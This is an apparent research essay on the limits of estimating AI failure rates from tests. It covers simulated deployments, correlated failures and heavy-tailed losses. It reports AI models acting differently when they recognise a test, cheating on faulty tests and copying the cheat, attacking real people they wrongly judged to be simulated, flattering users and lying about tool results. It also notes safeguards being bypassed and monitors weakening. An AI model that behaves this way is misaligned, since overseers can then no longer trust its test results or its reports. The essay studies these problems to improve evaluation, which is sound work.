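A known change in users or tasks is the easiest shift to correct for. Suppose long agent tasks make up 1% of tests but 20% of use, and the system fails on one in 10,000 of them and on one in 10 million short requests. Its overall failure rate is then about one in a million in testing and 20 in a million in use. The evaluator can test long tasks separately, then weight the two failure rates by each group's share of use. After incidents with a model built for long-running work, OpenAI paused its internal deployment and turned the observed failures into new evaluations. OpenAI reasoned that tests should match the distribution and length of real runs. Improvements on those evaluations carried over to safer behaviour in production.

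Drift is harder to handle because the shares of different inputs keep changing. If the unusual inputs in the earlier example doubled in frequency every month, they would go from one in 10 million to one in 1,000 in a little over 13 months. An evaluator who drew 1,000 requests each month would probably see none of them in the first eleven months. By the time they appeared in the sample, the assistant's failure rate would already be far above the original bound.

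Adversaries look for inputs where f(x) is high, however improbable those inputs are in the tests. If one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds one time in ten, p is at least one in a million even if no ordinary user ever sees a failure. Attackers can also keep trying, and an attack with a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 attempts. According to the UK government, the country's AI Security Institute (AISI) could still bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, although the time needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours. The hours of expert effort needed to find an attack describe this risk better than a failure rate on random prompts, which gives almost no information about what a determined person can find.

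Ordinary users also change their behaviour in response to the model. People who find that a new assistant handles short programming jobs well will give it longer ones, and may check its work less. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) names this kind of adaptation as a major concern for any forecast based on past traffic. No sample taken before release can include this adaptation, because users can't adapt to a model they haven't used.

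### Simulating a deployment before release

The method in that announcement is the most direct attempt so far to test a language model on its deployment distribution. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next response. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the responses. The share that shows an undesired behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release, when the same grader measures the actual rate.

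The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data, and excluded business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The rates therefore describe a large part of use, but not all of it.

The study tracked 20 categories of behaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After release, they improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on April 20, a day before they first looked at the outcomes.

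The forecasts were compared with two other methods. *Challenging Prompts*, an evaluation that OpenAI reports for new models, consists of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. It covers only nine categories of disallowed content. The *previous-rate baseline* assumes that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the last model.

A selection of the GPT-5.4 results shows how uneven the forecasts were. All rates are per 100,000 responses:

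| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Stating facts the model has made up | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

### How good were the forecasts?

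The simulation usually predicted correctly whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In the disallowed-content categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive releases in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did in 7 (54%). Across all the tracked categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes at least that large.

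Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the evaluation predicted no change, but the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 2.5 each time. Without these three ties, the simulation scores nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven out of ten, which is a much smaller lead. It is still fair to count the ties against the older method, because the absence of failures on hard prompts did not indicate that the rate in use was about to change.

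Predicted and actual rates were also strongly correlated on a logarithmic scale, at 0.91 over 60 pairs of category and release. However, some behaviours are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. On the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that copies the rates of GPT-5.2.

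Williams and colleagues' preregistered main comparison gave the same result. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation beat the previous-rate baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This makes sense, since the previous model's rate is hard to beat when little has changed. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, so a developer can't use the simulation only where it works best.

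The simulation gave better rate estimates than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmatory, because they found and corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of the simulated conversations would have caught it before release. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of only about three. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts, with the largest errors roughly ten times that.

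### Was it the prompts or the environment?

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues could separate the error caused by the prompts from the error caused by the simulated environment. They ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator on its own conversations. The prompts in this run were right, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the environment. They then compared this run with the simulation based on GPT-5.2's conversations, which differed only in its prompts.

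The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one in production, and they have since fixed it.

In the terms of the likelihood-ratio bound, the average of w over the failures was at most about 2.5 in every category. That is encouraging for behaviours that occur a few times in 100,000 responses, but it doesn't carry over to much rarer ones. Each of these categories includes failures from many kinds of conversation, and changes in how often those conversations occur partly cancel out. When only one narrow kind of request can trigger a failure, there is nothing to cancel out, and the failure rate changes by the same factor as the frequency of that request.

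Agents make the environment harder to reproduce, because their actions depend on files, networks and other systems that change constantly. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When this model had little information, a judge shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. When it had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Simulated and real GPT-5.4 sessions also had similar rates of misbehaviour.

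### A distribution that does not stay fixed

The same data suggest that a deployment may not have a single distribution. Williams and colleagues tracked the rate of each behaviour from week to week while the model stayed the same. For the median category, the rate varied more within one deployment than it changed from one model to the next. The change of model made the bigger difference only for the quarter of categories with the largest variation.

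Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and made other adjustments during these periods, so changes in usage may not explain all the variation. Some of it may also be noise. If the 200,000 GPT-5 conversations were spread evenly over their 14 weeks, a behaviour with a rate of five in 100,000 would appear less than once a week on average. The cause matters little for an upper bound, though, because a rate measured in August may not hold in October even if nobody replaces the model. Any claimed failure probability therefore needs a date. Williams and colleagues think that using only the most recent conversations would have improved their forecasts.

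They also measured how much an older sample reduces accuracy. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, when its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the chats. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts ranked two models correctly 63.9% of the time, modestly better than chance. Two years of drift and a different group of users increased the typical error by about 40%. An outside auditor without access to private data could reasonably accept that increase, provided that the behaviour is common enough to show up in 100,000 conversations.

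However the prompts are chosen, sample size limits how rare a failure a test is likely to find. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. OpenAI puts the lowest rate its experiments can practically measure at one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 12,500 times a day, and one at a rate of one in 10 million messages would still occur 250 times.

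The search for new kinds of misbehaviour also can't detect kinds below a certain rate. The audit found none in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, which supports the claim that no new kind occurred in more than about three in 100,000 conversations. This claim assumes that the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times. The only direct evidence for that assumption is that the audit caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

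### Models that recognise tests

A model can also create a shift if it detects that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. Simple features, such as exam-style questions, often gave the evaluations away. Simulated deployments were much harder to detect, with only 5.1% labelled as evaluations.

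Other models can also tell evaluations from real conversations, though less reliably on a more varied set of transcripts. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and measured how often each model rated an evaluation as more test-like than a real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

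A clean record can be much less informative if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests, mistakes 5.4% of real conversations for tests, and never fails when it believes it is in a test. Out of 1,000 clean tests, only about ten show how it behaves when it believes a conversation is real. The model takes 94.6% of conversations in use for real, but only 1% of tests, so the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in use is about 28% instead of 0.3%. If it recognised every test, no number of clean results would bound that rate, because a safe model and one that is safe only in tests would be equally likely to produce them.

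This calculation is a worst case because it assumes that a model which can recognise a test when asked will also do so unprompted, and will act on it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that detecting an evaluation and changing behaviour because of it can vary partly independently. Recent experiments have found different rates at which detection leads to a change in behaviour.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the evaluations than in comparable production work. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the results in opposite directions. If models always behaved worse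 in tests, a clean test record would understate their safety in deployment.

A small experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single artificial task. Still, it shows that two successive versions can respond very differently to the same cue, so an evaluator can't measure the effect on one model and apply the same correction to later ones.

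Developers have published little about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its measured failure rates. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't adjust the failure rates. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one frontier model because it mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

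Models are also recognising tests more often, and this recognition is becoming harder to measure. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let overseers see what AI systems are doing are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Evaluators usually count such cases by reading the model's written reasoning. Li and colleagues warn that this count is a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the count means less as the reasoning becomes less informative.

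Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as evidence of a real problem even when the model believed nothing was at stake. A model can make the same mistake about real people in deployment, so an evaluator who discarded such failures would set the bound too low.

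The best available check is to compare how often the model appears to recognize that it is being tested, in the tests and in real use. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways, and in the simulated deployments all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar check to another model. It finds that the model's outputs mentioned being tested about as often in the safety evaluations as in real use, except in tests that tried to break the model's safeguards.

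Matching rates are easiest to achieve for ordinary conversations, where failures are least severe. Replayed traffic contains few situations where a model could do catastrophic harm, so evaluators have to construct them, and models recognise constructed tests most easily. GPT-5.2 stated in its reasoning that it was in an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of production conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of actual alignment evaluations, depending on the group.

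## When does a low average failure rate hide a large loss?

Even if an evaluator knows the failure probability p exactly, the actual harm can be far from the forecast that p implies. Failures that share a cause occur together or not at all, and a few failures may do more damage than all the others combined.

### A million copies of one system

Suppose a developer runs N copies of an assistant. Each has probability p of failing on a given day, and any two copies' outcomes have correlation ρ. The number of failures S has a mean of Np whatever ρ is. Its variance is the variance for independent copies, Np(1 − p), multiplied by the same design effect as for correlated tests:

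$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = Np(1-p)\left(1+(N-1)\rho\right).$$

With a million copies, a correlation of one in a million doubles the variance, and no realistic test could detect a correlation that weak.

The table compares four ways a million copies can each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day. Every row has a mean of one failure a day.

| How failures arise | ρ | Standard deviation of S | Chance of a day without failures | A very bad day |
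|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy fails independently | 0 | 1 | 37% | Ten or more failures, once in 9 million days |
| On one day in 10,000, a fault gives every copy a 1% chance of failing | 0.01 | 100 | 99.99% | About 10,000 failures, once in 10,000 days |
| Copies fail independently, but on one day in 100 million a fault strikes all of them | 0.01 | 100 | 37% | A million failures, once in 100 million days |
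| On one day in a million, a fault strikes all copies, and nothing else ever fails | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9999% | A million failures, once in a million days |

The two fleets with ρ = 0.01 have the same mean and variance, but one fleet's worst day is a hundred times worse than the other's. That fleet is also almost impossible to distinguish from the independent fleet, because the two behave alike on all but one day in 100 million.

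Adding copies doesn't make the total predictable either. When ρ is positive, its standard deviation never falls below √(ρ(1 − p)/p) times the mean. That limit is 100 times the mean when ρ is 0.01 and p is one in a million.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how machines that seem independent can fail together. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), nearly a third of the city lost power. The company's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before going ahead. This procedure had worked in smaller outages. That day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in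 the city, that many stopped at intersections, and that the company suspended service until the next afternoon.

The cars shared a power cut and a queue for confirmation, and a test of one car at one dark signal would have revealed neither problem. Some of the stopped cars also blocked others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. An event like this would barely show up in Waymo's crash statistics, since a stopped car that nobody hits doesn't count as a crash. But Axios warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or during a fire.

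A developer's own software update can cause many failures at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no launch evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI thinks that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination.

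All the conversations of that weekend count as one observation when estimating how often an update goes wrong. OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind since the model's launch a year earlier. Even if all five had gone well, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that the next one is bad would have been 45%, despite the billions of messages users had sent in that time.

### Why insurers are excluding AI losses

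Insurance relies on losses being independent. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year, so its expected cost is $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, $135 million would cover them in more than 99.9% of years. If the claims instead all come at once, when an AI model that every client relies on fails, the expected cost is the same, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer owes $10 billion. Each additional client would add $1 million to that loss.

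Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, argues in Reinsurance News that traditional insurance relies on "uncorrelated, diversifiable risk pools", and that insurers have no good way to price or reinsure correlated AI losses with existing structures. He was talking mainly about economic disruption, but the same reasoning applies to a faulty model.

In 2025 and 2026, large American insurers began to exclude AI from ordinary liability policies. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, though AIG had no immediate plans to do so. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers made similar requests. State regulators reportedly approved more than 80% of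 them, and the first exclusions took effect in January 2026.

Many insurers can now use standard wording to exclude AI risks. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three clauses from ISO, which drafts policy forms for the industry. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Berkley has gone further in several specialist lines. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* calls its exclusion the first "absolute" AI exclusion.

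According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers that exclude AI from their policies say that AI systems are opaque, that their losses are hard to model, and that they could cause systemic or large-scale harm. Only the last reason concerns correlation, so the exclusions are weak evidence about how correlated AI failures are. They show that insurers don't trust anyone's estimate, including their own. Some insurers, including Munich Re and the start-up Armilla, which works with Lloyd's of London, will sell separate cover for AI.

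Others in the industry think the exclusions go too far. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, expects a broad exclusion to create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that public policy should help build an AI insurance market, because available cover would speed up adoption.

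### Two safeguards with the same blind spot

Correlation does even more damage to safeguards, because the case for using several of them rests on multiplying small numbers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two checks both fail as

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If each check misses one dangerous action in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss one in a million. If ρ is 0.1, both miss about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many. Even a correlation of 0.001 doubles the joint miss rate. The worst possible case is one in 1,000, when the second check catches nothing that the first one missed.

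Programs that vote, as in Butler and Finelli's example, have the same weakness. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities worked separately to write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence predicts. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

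Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation the year before. Some inputs are harder than others, for every programmer. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input x. Two teams that never communicate will still both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, that gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X)),$$

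which equals p² only if every input is equally hard. To return to the two checks, suppose that 1% of dangerous actions are disguised in some way, that each check misses a tenth of those, and that neither check ever misses anything else. Each then misses one dangerous action in 1,000 overall, and both miss one in 10,000. This amounts to a correlation of about 0.1, although on any particular action the two checks err independently.

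The model assumes that both teams find the same inputs hard. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller relaxed this assumption in 1989 by giving each development method its own θ. The extra term is then a covariance instead of a variance, so it can be negative. Two safeguards that are weak on opposite kinds of input can therefore fail together less often than independent ones. For example, there is little reason to expect a filter that reads an agent's messages and a rule that limits its spending to fail on the same cases.

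### Correlated errors between language models

Developers often use one language model to check another, so it matters whether models make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Some agreement is unsurprising, since a good exam question has a tempting wrong answer. But pairs of accurate models agreed on their errors more often than weaker pairs, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore overlap more.

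In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. By the formula for effective sample size, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%.

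Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But human disagreement explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

Pairwise correlation can also understate how often a large group fails together, as it did for the two fleets with ρ = 0.01. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that models with identical error rates and identical pairwise correlations can still differ in how often they all fail. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate is uncertain (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), and any mistakes in the answer key would also look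 like joint failures. No vote or routing system that picks one of the models' answers can succeed on a problem that they all fail.

The obvious remedy is to combine models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models from five families by measuring how often two models accept the same false claim. In one comparison, based on the models' internal activations instead of their text, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and a different way of reading the activations showed no reduction. These readings were wrong about a fifth of the time, so even two independent ones would have shared many errors.

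When misses are rare, p₁p₂ is tiny, so nearly all joint misses come from correlation. If two checks each miss one case in 1,000, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut their joint misses by 28%. They would still both miss about one case in 3,800, which is about 260 times the rate for independent checks. This calculation uses a correlation from common errors, and the correlation for rare ones could be higher or lower.

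Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The evaluator asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is larger than 72 and that it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent with each other. Models trained to be consistent give such answers more often.

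### Common causes in fault trees

Nuclear and aerospace engineers have long had to include shared failures in their calculations. Their main tool, *probabilistic risk assessment*, estimates the chance of an accident from the chances of the events that lead to it. A *fault tree* starts from the accident and works backwards through those events. An AND gate joins events that must all occur, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough. If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, adding the probabilities is accurate enough when they are small.

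Engineers who can name a common cause of failure model it as a separate event. Suppose checks A and B each fail on their own one time in 1,000, and an event C, such as a corrupted settings file, disables both one time in 10,000. A dangerous action gets through if C occurs or if A and B both fail on their own, which has a probability of about 101 in a million. Multiplying the two checks' total failure rates, each about 1.1 in 1,000, as if they were independent gives 1.2 in a million. That is too low by a factor of more than 80 because C disables both checks at once.

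For causes that nobody can name, engineers use a *beta factor*: they assume that a share β of each component's failures comes from some shared cause that disables every backup at once. Two components with failure probability p then fail together with probability

$$\beta p + \left((1-\beta)p\right)^2.$$

If p is one in 1,000 and β is 10%, the result is again about one in 10,000. More detailed versions allow a cause to disable only some of the components in a large group. Engineers can estimate β for pumps, valves and generators from decades of operating records.

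AI developers have no such records. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adds that a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and that an AI system can fail in ways no one drew in the tree. It recommends estimating probabilities only to within a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, and writing down every assumption. An analyst can still draw a tree whose components are whole models, filters and human reviewers, but the estimate then depends heavily on β. If two checks each miss one case in 1,000, both miss about one case in 91,000 when β is 1%, and about one in 2,500 when β is 40%, which is close to the correlation between Kohli's judges.

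### Failures that spread

Systems can also fail together because one failure causes the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents received programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. Their instructions were not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

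When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier code. An automatic check marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The shared record is part of the input, so a test of isolated agents samples from a distribution that leaves it out.

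Catching the cheat only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the check had accepted the cheat than afterwards. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat carried no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

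Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later, but warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

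How strongly cheating spreads depends heavily on the model and the task, so an evaluator would have to measure it for each system. Vaid ran most of the experiments on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and planted the first cheat in most of them. Every task was a programming problem that no agent could pass honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

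In a simple model, each failure triggers R further failures on average. If R is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, a single failure can spread through much of the population. Tests of isolated agents estimate how often a first failure occurs, but they don't measure R. Vaid's suggestions to accept work only after it has passed hidden tests, and to get warnings to the team before then, would lower R.

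### When a few losses dominate the total

To include the severity of failures as well as their number, let X be the loss from one failure. A common model for heavy-tailed losses is the *Pareto distribution*,

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for } x \ge m,$$

where m is the smallest loss and the *tail index* α determines how quickly larger losses become rare. At α = 1.1, losses above $10 million are only about 13 times rarer than losses above $1 million.

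The expected loss is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1, which comes to 11m at α = 1.1. If α is 1 or less, no finite expected value exists, and the average of a growing sample keeps rising without limit. Between 1 and 2 the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The law of large numbers then holds, but the central limit theorem in its usual form does not, and the typical error of an average over n losses shrinks in proportion to

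$$n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$$

instead of 1/√n. At α = 1.1 the exponent is −1/11, so halving the error takes 2¹¹, or 2,048, times as much data. With a finite variance it takes four times as much.

The same expression gives the share of the expected loss that comes from events rarer than one loss in n:

| Tail index α | Extra data needed to halve the typical error | Share of expected loss from events rarer than 1 in 1,000 losses | Rarer than 1 in a million |
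|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | No finite mean to estimate | – | – |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 53% | 28% |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 25% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 4 times | 1% | 0.01% |

At α = 1.1, an analyst with records of 1,000 losses has probably seen few or none of the events that make up more than half of the expected loss. As the sample size grows, the proportion of samples whose average falls below the true mean approaches 1/α, or 91%. Most analysts would therefore underestimate the expected loss, and a few would greatly overestimate it.

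Here n is the number of losses, not the number of tests. If a system fails once in a million requests, a billion requests yield about 1,000 losses, so we can know the failure rate p to within a few per cent and still know very little about the total harm.

Nassim Taleb argues that forecasting whether an event will happen is a different task from forecasting how much harm it will do, and that when losses are heavy-tailed, being good at the first is little evidence of being good at the second. He also argues that a record without extreme losses is weak evidence of low risk in such domains, because most samples contain no extreme losses. With Pasquale Cirillo, he applied these ideas to deaths in wars over two thousand years and in major epidemics. Both datasets looked like draws from a distribution with no finite mean. For wars, they estimated that the true average death toll is considerably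 higher than the average in the historical record.

We don't know whether AI losses behave like this. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, finds too little data on the impact of AI to fit a distribution, and proposes borrowing one from a similar process that doesn't involve AI. The analyst then mixes in a small probability of a heavy-tailed loss. Until there is enough data on real losses, experts have to estimate both that probability and the tail index. The table shows how much the choice of tail index matters.

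### Does it help that real losses are bounded?

Losses have an upper limit. A war can't kill more people than are alive, and a company can't destroy more wealth than exists. The mean and variance are therefore finite whatever α is, and the classical theorems apply. Cirillo and Taleb build this limit into their estimates, but they argue that a very high limit has little effect on what a sample looks like.

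Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000 and α = 1.1, and are capped at $10 trillion. The cap lowers the expected loss only from $11,000 to $10,000. The standard deviation becomes finite but is still about $47 million, so an analyst would need about 2.2 billion recorded losses to estimate the mean with a standard error of 10% of its value. In a sample of a million losses, the chance that any reaches the cap is one in 100,000, so the cap almost never changes the data. The largest 0.1% of losses still account for 49% of the expected loss, compared with 53% without the cap.

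When α is below 1, the limit on losses makes the mean finite, but its value depends on where the analyst sets the limit. At α = 0.8, the expected loss is about $496,000 with a limit of $10 trillion and $788,000 with a limit of $100 trillion. The analyst could not tell from any realistic sample which limit is right.

The expected loss is easier to estimate when the limit on losses is low. If no event can cost more than $1 million, the expected loss at α = 1.1 is about $6,000, and about 3,000 recorded losses are enough to estimate it with a standard error of 10%. Developers can sometimes impose such a limit, for example by capping what an agent may spend or delete without approval. But the cap has to hold for the whole event. If one faulty update makes a million agents each lose $1 million, the total loss is $1 trillion even though every agent stayed within its cap. Releasing an update to a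 few copies at a time limits how many agents a single fault can reach before someone notices.

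## Can the frequency of unseen failures be extrapolated from tests?

Sometimes it can, but only if the tests record how close the system came to failing. Suppose a town's river has not come over the flood wall in a hundred years of records. If the town recorded only that the wall held each year, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the yearly chance of a flood. If it recorded the highest water level each year, it can see how quickly high levels become rare and estimate how often the river would reach the top of the wall.

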